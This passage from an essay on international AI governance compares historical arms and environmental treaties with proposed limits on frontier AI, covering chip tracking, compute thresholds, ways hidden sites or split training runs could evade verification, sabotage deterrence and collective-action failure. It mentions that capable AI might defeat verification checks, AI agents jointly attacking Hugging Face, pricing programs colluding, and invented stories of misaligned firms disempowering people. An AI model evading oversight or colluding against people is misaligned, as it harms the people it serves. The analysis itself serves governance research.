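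The United States had a strong interest in acting whatever other countries did. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it long-run benefits of over $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefit would have been more than $1 trillion. These figures suggest that the United States, the largest economy, did not face a prisoner's dilemma, although Barrett (1999) lists the ozone layer among problems that resemble one "in their primitive forms". Poorer countries had more to gain by free riding, so the Protocol's trade restrictions and payments probably mattered more for them.

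Industry could also adapt. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements.

Members report their own production and trade, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

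Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds them all, and in 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that every country has ratified the treaty and cites the 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. According to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), unusual weather enlarged the 2026 hole, but it would have been larger still if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 levels.

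The Montreal Protocol's main weakness is an exemption for chemicals that manufacturers use to make other chemicals. Negotiators expected this use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that it instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that the resulting leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it offered to place the technology under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a committee whose consultants included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could divert uranium from a civilian plant to make bombs. It proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority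 would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN in June 1946. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great power able to veto the punishment. He also wanted Soviet uranium surveyed first, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, a member of the US cabinet, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips: American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

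The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied by proposing the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have lost its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

Small, matched steps usually make this kind of exchange safer because neither side risks much at once, but they are hard to design when one side has weapons and the other has secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have seemed a grave threat to the Soviets, since inspectors looking for a bomb programme would also see much else.

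The order of steps was probably not the decisive obstacle, though. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, although two senior American science advisers had warned in 1944 that a rival could catch up within four years. In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

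Zaidi and Dafoe think better negotiation would probably not have succeeded, because there were so many obstacles. Similar military strength might have helped, because the two sides could then have offered each other similar concessions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study that found the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China objects to American plans for a lead in AI for much the same reason.

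### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, placed fewer limits on the countries that already had the bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either, which matters to a country that wants a bomb only if its neighbour has one.

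The International Atomic Energy Agency checks members' declarations and inspects their civilian nuclear material. At first it mainly inspected sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that accepted them.

In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991.

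The gap between Kennedy's fear and the actual count does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was trying to win support for limits on testing, so he had reason to stress the danger. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty probably made this pressure easier to apply by providing inspections and a shared rule to point to.

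The nuclear powers' side of the bargain has fared worse. Geo News reports that the nine nuclear powers had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, the NPT's 191 members failed to agree on a joint review for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports that the United States had accused Iran of refusing inspectors access to sites bombed in 2025. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The treaty's rules still apply without a joint review, but members who think the nuclear powers have broken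 their promise have less reason to comply.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) separates treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which try to keep a technology out of reach, from bans that leave the technology available but prohibit the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is a ban. Members may study dangerous germs for medicine and defence but may not develop, produce or stockpile them as weapons.

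The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons, and it was safer if other countries did not develop a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, so it appeared to have a similar interest.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek,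 a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. This was another case in which inspections thorough enough to build trust could also expose too much sensitive information.

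The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. In 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes the convention's effectiveness partly to members' right to demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site. No member had used that right by the time the declared stockpiles were gone, so any benefit came from deterrence, which is hard to measure.

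### What the successes had in common

The Montreal Protocol and the NPT did better than the other two cases. Both gave members something that outsiders could not easily get, which was trade in chemicals under the Protocol and help with nuclear power under the NPT. Both also had some independent way to detect cheating, and many members had an alternative to what they gave up. The negotiators also accepted unequal terms, so the Protocol gave poor countries longer to stop using CFCs and the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

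None of these features was enough by itself. Baruch proposed the most intrusive controls, and his plan never took effect. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons as an alternative to biological ones but still cheated. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that success depends on whether a limit is feasible and whether states want it, given how useful and how horrible they consider the weapon. That fits the American decision to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet government evidently judged the same weapons differently.

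Four cases can't show which features caused success, because there are more plausible explanations than cases and several of the features occur together. Governments also tend to negotiate where agreement already looks possible, so inspections may accompany successful treaties without causing the success. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch episode as a single observation and advise readers to learn more from how people made decisions than from the outcome.

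### Comparing AI

| | Montreal Protocol | Baruch Plan | NPT | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Moderate | Small at the time | Civilian power, which members keep | Medicine, which members keep | Very large |
| Substitutes | New chemicals | None for the bomb | An ally's protection, for some | Nuclear weapons, for some | Slower or narrower AI, for some uses |
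| Visibility | Air samples reveal emissions | Secret mines and plants | Large plants, but Iraq hid some | Small laboratories, easy to hide | Large data centres, but not what they run |
| Capable actors | A small group of producers | One state, soon two | Dozens of states | Dozens of states | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Agreement about harm | Strong, and growing | Broad, but Stalin was less worried | Broad | Broad | Disputed |

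Few actors can build advanced AI, which makes a treaty easier, but its commercial value makes one harder. DuPont could lose its CFC business and remain a large company, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little business besides AI. There is also little agreement about AI's harms, because the worst ones people fear have not happened.

The best reason to think a treaty on AI could be easier to reach than one on nuclear weapons is that losing control of AI would hurt whoever caused it, whereas a country can build a bomb and keep control of it. A government that feared losing control would need much less persuading to join. Nobody has an AI system that poses this danger yet, so no country would have to give one up the way the United States would have had to give up its bombs. The two leading states could also make a treaty conditional on both ratifying it, and a few companies make the advanced chips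 that most other countries would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty that would halt work on superintelligence until it is safe. It would take effect in stages and borrows from existing treaties.

However, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The four cases fit that finding. The Montreal Protocol did not limit a weapon, the NPT let the great powers keep their bombs, and the great powers that gave up biological weapons still had nuclear ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents for AI. That is right about their inspectors, but the treaties never made the great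 powers give up their most valuable weapon. The 1972 treaty on missile defences may be the nearest exception, but the defences it limited were expensive and worked poorly.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons become less useful beyond a certain number. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, so it can accept a cap without losing much. AI has no obvious point at which further improvements add little. A government that expects each improvement to bring more wealth and military power has a reason to refuse any limit, even one its rival accepts.

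The pessimistic argument is stronger for a treaty that limits AI in general. The historical record supports it, while the hopeful argument depends on governments believing in a danger they have not yet seen. The hopeful argument applies better to a narrow ban on systems that nobody knows how to control, because it would leave states free to use ordinary AI for business and defence. Governments would still have to agree on which systems to ban, and those are much harder to define than a list of five chemicals.

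## Could an agreement to limit AI be checked and enforced?

An agreement to limit AI would depend on verification, or checking that each party keeps to it. This is difficult because a computer training a forbidden AI model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Roussel and colleagues concede that a lack of verification could make a moratorium impossible even if it served each state's interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can survive some hidden progress, so the checks don't have to expose every breach immediately.

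### Why inspectors would start with chips

An inspector would want to know who is training a model, how much computing power they are using, what the model can do and what safeguards it has. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds what people use the model for once it is trained. Rivals can see very little of this directly. Anyone can copy code and training data in secret, and a new algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads.

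*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concentrates on chips because they are physical objects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory these processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

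Inspectors would have to track new chips, find undeclared old ones, and make sure the declared ones were not used for anything forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and conclude that finding undeclared chips is the task most likely to become impossible, because inspectors would be looking for sites they did not know existed.

### Looking from outside

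A chip register would track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it, so inspectors would notice if one failed to arrive. It would also show a rival how much computing power a country had and where. Governments could set one up fairly quickly for new chips, because so few factories make them, but thieves or smugglers could still divert chips in transit.

Old chips are a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large ones, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

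Satellites can search for data centres without the other country's permission, and they reveal only what is visible from above. The best clue is the cooling equipment. Researchers often measure the size of a data centre in H100s, after an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the clue disappears as the number falls:

| H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Rarely on such a small building |
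| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But 100 H100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container, which looks like any other container from above.

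Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, which use almost as much power at night as during the day. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern, and US officials have identified 137 such mines. Inspectors would also need the other country's electricity companies to share their records, which might expose factories and military sites unrelated to AI.

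Power records are least useful for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If inspectors visited 1,000 of the sites above 0.1 MW at random each year, they would have a 3 to 10 per cent chance of reaching any particular one that year. A government deliberately hiding a site could make it even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

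*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centres.

### Looking inside

On-site inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. But cameras wouldn't show what the chips were computing, and inspectors who looked more closely might learn commercial or military secrets. Harack and his co-authors advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that they can admit inspectors later.

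Hardware could do some of the checking without revealing as much. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Both governments inspect the equipment in a data centre and monitor it for tampering.
2. While the data centre works, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that match one exact set of data without revealing it.
3. The owner later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together.
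4. Programs there confirm that the data match the codes and check whether the work followed the rules.
5. The other government learns the result but never sees the data.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these codes. Adding new features to chips would take years, and each side might suspect the other's chips of having hidden functions, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices attached to the network would be simpler to make and inspect. Harack and his co-authors think engineers might build and install such devices after only several months of concentrated work, but don't know how long large-scale use would take or how much it would cost.

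Overall, they judge that governments can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) likewise finds that several research problems need significant progress first. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that measuring only totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, probably won't be enough. Scher and Thiergart also warn that highly capable AI systems might be able to defeat the checks.

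A whistleblower might report a secret project or a new algorithm that no satellite could detect, and governments can set up protected reporting channels and interviews faster than they can replace hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, so inspectors could plausibly keep in touch with many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research.

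But researchers can lie, and interviews can become a cover for spying. A promise of protection also means little to someone whose own government runs the secret project. Harack and colleagues therefore regard information from people as a useful supplement that an agreement should not depend on.

Several imperfect methods of detecting violations can be fairly reliable when combined. If three methods each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5 per cent. The chance would be lower if the same government were working to defeat all three.

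### How many chips, for how many days?

The MIRI draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. It spends some of its time waiting for data. If it achieves 40 per cent of that speed, it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, operations a day. A run of 10²⁴ operations would then take about 29,000 chip-days, for example 1,000 chips working for 29 days.

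Other proposals set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list one at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷. The same calculation shows how long it would take to reach each limit:

| Limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | About 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | About 800 |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | About 80,000 |

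To reach 10²⁷ operations within a year, a developer would need a site of about 80 MW, which satellites would probably detect. The hardware to reach 10²⁴ in the same time would fit in a shipping container. These estimates assume H100 chips, and a developer using newer, faster chips would need fewer.

MIRI's limit is therefore far too low to police by satellite. Its draft treaty instead requires any group of more than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to reach the limit. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat that training run. A higher limit would be easier to check but would leave less margin for error.

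### A target that shrinks

These numbers also change with time. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. By then, a project that satellites can find now would be small enough to hide almost anywhere.

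Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. A jump like that could make a treaty's limit obsolete before inspectors knew about it.

Developers may also be able to split a training run across several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would have as much computing power as one with 10,000, but none would need cooling towers. Splitting a run has usually been inefficient because chips have to exchange results constantly during training. Harack and colleagues assume that the loss of efficiency will become small, and conclude that an agreement would have to cover small data centres too.

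A chip register is less affected by these changes than satellite monitoring, because it tracks each chip wherever it goes. But as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls, each missing chip matters more. Starting the register later makes this worse, because more chips will have left the factories unrecorded.

### Stop, or go slowly

The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt that might last decades. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. The treaty would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, because otherwise better algorithms would gradually make the limit on computing power ineffective. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. MIRI thinks its plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but admits governments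 don't yet have the political will.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also known as Plan A, proposes letting AI development continue under joint control. It is a fictional account of what its authors want governments to do, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

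Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, describes a plan in which the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then locate existing chips and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at about the level of the best human experts, followed by years of using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

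MIRI calls relying on AI to solve that problem "an irresponsible gamble", since the early systems might be neither trustworthy nor clever enough. Plan A gives more weight to the risk that an agreement would not last through a long halt. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the recently expired treaty on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia had already suspended in 2023.

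Hidden chips are another reason for Plan A's time limit. Plan A expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. China has about 1.12 million chips by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 17,000. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, 200 times MIRI's limit. Plan A estimates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* calls its model of secret projects a best guess and acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

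Algorithmic progress may be a more serious problem for Plan A. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one within nine years. The trend may well slow before then, but Plan A has to last more than a decade. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the plan does nothing to stop research into more efficient algorithms. Astral Codex Ten mentions some easy ways to slow such progress, but says stopping it might require measures that look authoritarian. MIRI's research ban addresses the problem more directly, but it is much harder to verify than a limit on chips.

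Plan A also depends on equipment that doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to develop, compared with Harack and colleagues' five. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim that the two governments would not have to trust each other. Friedman argues that they would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips each had, the monitoring devices, and the people who settled disputes.

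Either plan could include a clause delaying its obligations until enough countries had joined, as the Montreal Protocol did. For an agreement based on chips, which countries join matters more than how many. A hundred signatories would control few new chips without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China claims Taiwan and would probably refuse to let it sign as a state, so the United States might have to arrange Taiwan's participation separately.

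Waiting for others also gives a government time to hide chips before it has to declare them. The signatories could reduce this danger by starting the chip register at once and delaying only the limits on training. MIRI's staged version similarly starts with transparency and builds up to the full halt.

### Sanctions, chips and sabotage

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds. The MIRI draft's first responses to a violation are diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. It would also deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. An embargo would work well against a country that has to import chips, but less well against China, which makes chips of its own. It would also work slowly, because it wouldn't remove the chips a country already has.

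The speed of enforcement matters because a country might break the agreement openly. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit in seven hours and reach 10²⁷ operations in less than ten months. Sanctions could not work within seven hours and might not work within ten months. MIRI considers dismantling the chips and the factories that make them instead, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but rejects this because people would lose the AI they already use.

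Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that tried to use AI to take control of the world could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, for example through cyberattacks, and if that failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note that Plan A relies on a similar threat.

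The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is very likely to succeed. Suppose a state would gain 10 by completing its project and lose 1 if a rival wrecked it. It would go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeded 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Losing a data centre is a weak deterrent when the prize is so large, so the threat works mainly if the government believes its project can't succeed. It is harder to convince a government of this if the project is spread over many sites or copies of the model survive elsewhere.

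Critics also object that the red lines are unclear. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates against an attack that everyone can see, but AI may take over research gradually, with no obvious point at which a rival should act. A government might strike too late or strike a harmless project. The target might retaliate, and the two most likely opponents both have nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states can already sabotage each other's projects, so the danger exists whether or not anyone plans for it. They want governments to agree in advance which projects are unacceptable, especially those in which AI improves itself without human help, and how the response would escalate. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

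These are sensible ways to make a bad situation less dangerous, but sabotage still can't replace verification. A government can't respond to a forbidden project until it knows about it, and the inspections needed to detect one depend on much of the same undeveloped technology as verifying a treaty. If inspections became reliable, governments could usually try milder penalties before resorting to sabotage.

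### Who controls the off switch?

Strong enforcement could itself be dangerous. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include remote kill switches for chips. A government that could shut down a reckless laboratory's computers this way could also shut down those of a newspaper that criticised it. Officials with the power to approve training runs could favour companies that supported them, and a government could use a register of researchers to intimidate scientists.

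Other countries would also have little say. Under MIRI's draft, the governing council would start with only the United States and China as members. Under Plan A, other countries would have little real voting power, but they would receive access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

MIRI admits that its treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism but thinks the current course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument assumes that somebody could control it, which MIRI treats as unlikely in the rest of the paper. It will also fail to persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, since surveillance would start now for a benefit that might never come.

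The danger depends partly on the design. Equipment that reports only whether a data centre has followed the rules would give officials less to misuse than permanent access to everything inside it. MIRI also suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. If a shutdown needed both American and Chinese consent, neither government could use it alone against its critics or competitors. But a government that broke the agreement could veto its own punishment, as Baruch feared.

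## Is human collective action the binding constraint on steering AI?

MIRI thinks its proposed treaty would work if governments had the political will to adopt it. They may lack that will because they don't trust one another, because they don't think the danger is great, or because people with influence over them profit from the way AI is being developed now. They may also doubt that researchers could make good use of a halt. A better treaty would help with distrust but do little about the other obstacles.

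A binding constraint is the limit whose loosening would most improve the outcome while the others stay the same. The economists Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco popularised the idea in 2005 for advising poor countries. If firms have nothing profitable to invest in, cheaper loans won't make a country's economy grow, even if its banks are bad. The equivalent test for AI is to imagine removing one limit, with everything else unchanged, and ask how much danger remains.

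The answer depends on how broadly one defines each constraint. Narrowly defined, solving collective action means that people can make and keep any agreement that everyone involved prefers to having none. Companies that thought the danger was small would still race, because they would see no reason to agree to anything else. Broadly defined, it means that people do whatever is best for humanity. That would solve almost everything, so the claim that collective action is the binding constraint would be true by definition, and only the narrow definition makes it worth testing.

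### Competition without a culprit

Scott Alexander's well-known blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes how competition can destroy what the competitors value. In what he calls a multipolar trap, people can get ahead by sacrificing something they care about. Those who refuse fall behind, so eventually everyone makes the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. For example, if both parents in every family take jobs to bid for houses near good schools, house prices rise and the families end up with the same houses and less free time.

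Alexander considered authoritarian government as a solution to the coordination problem, but thought that less restrained foreign rivals would outcompete it. He hoped instead for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to end the competition and govern by human values, and thought a superintelligent AI might become one. His solution therefore depends on somebody first learning to align such an AI.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It argues that making them 95 per cent selfish would be enough to change the result. The public goods experiments only partly support this, because many players were willing to cooperate but contributions still fell when nobody could punish free riders.

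The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because those deals are faster, and eventually they can operate without people. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers are worse off. Countries with loose rules attract these companies and grow richer, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

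Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one person away. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure. The stories are invented, so they show how such a disaster could happen but not how likely it is.

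### Would better alignment be enough?

In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people would handle almost any danger better if they could reach beneficial deals more often. But he pointed out that every such story contains some other problem that people would like to cooperate to solve. One can work on that problem directly, so one should compare the benefits of doing that with those of improving cooperation.

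In Critch's stories, the other problem is alignment. The software pursues goals that nobody intended, and even the shareholders eventually stop receiving any profits. Christiano argued that the problems in the stories would largely disappear if each system did what its owner wanted. An aligned company could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals and still use its resources as its shareholders wished. He added that people in the stories accept poorly aligned systems because they are more capable. If research reduced the capability lost by aligning a system, people would sacrifice less alignment, even if they were no better at cooperating.

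"Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem," Critch answered, and solving it would require being good at both cooperation and alignment. He had never thought cooperation itself was the problem. He expected companies to make their systems reliable enough to give the systems' owners a competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than making them reliable enough for people to survive in an economy full of them.

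Christiano is right that alignment would rule out the outcome in which even the owners lose everything. But a company run by aligned AI could faithfully serve its shareholders and still harm everyone else, as companies run by people sometimes do. Aligning each system with its owner would not remove those externalities.

They also disagreed about whether AI systems present a new kind of coordination problem. Christiano thought reasonably well-aligned systems would have much the same difficulty coordinating as people do, so it was generally more useful to improve coordination between existing people and institutions than to study groups of learning programs. Critch thought the problem was different in kind, or at least had a distinctive connection to the risk of human extinction. He also thought Christiano undervalued technical tools for human cooperation, such as blockchain contracts that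 carry out their terms automatically.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) is closer to Critch's view. It describes a hypothetical case in which rival AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each system makes phantom bookings to secure tables for its users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty, even though each system has done what its designers asked. The paper concludes that AI's binding constraint is shifting from capability to coexistence.

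But restaurants and airlines overbooked long before AI, so the example supports Christiano's view that the problem is familiar. The greater difference may be speed. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while institutions can take months or years to respond.

Better coordination between AI systems can also harm people. Pricing programs have learned to keep prices high for customers without communicating with each other, and hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether cooperation between AI systems is good for people depends on whether the systems take people's interests into account.

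### Aligned systems, failing institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what could go wrong even if every AI system follows its instructions. It argues that institutions serve people fairly well partly because institutions need people. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already depend less on their citizens.

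People might see that they are losing influence to AI and still be unable to stop it. A company that kept close human oversight of its AI would lose business to one that didn't. A country that limited AI to preserve its citizens' influence would give up economic growth, so the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least say. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money, while it would no longer rely on them for tax revenue. Kulveit and his co-authors say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

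As Kulveit and colleagues suggest, well-aligned AI could help by warning people where events were leading and representing their interests. But a warning is of little use to a company that would go bankrupt if it were the only one to act on it. If their argument is correct, aligning each AI system would still leave a serious collective action problem.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario assumes every change makes the next one worse and nobody organises effective resistance. He argues that people respond to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has done. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI might similarly cause a political upheaval before the technology does. The local votes against data centres in 2026 show that people can organise against AI development,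 although most of those voters had other reasons.

This makes a slow decline without opposition less likely. But resistance is itself collective action, so the objection shows only that people may be better at it than Kulveit and his co-authors assume. People would also have to resist early, because a government with automated police and soldiers might be able to stop protests before they grew.

### If nobody knows how to make AI safe

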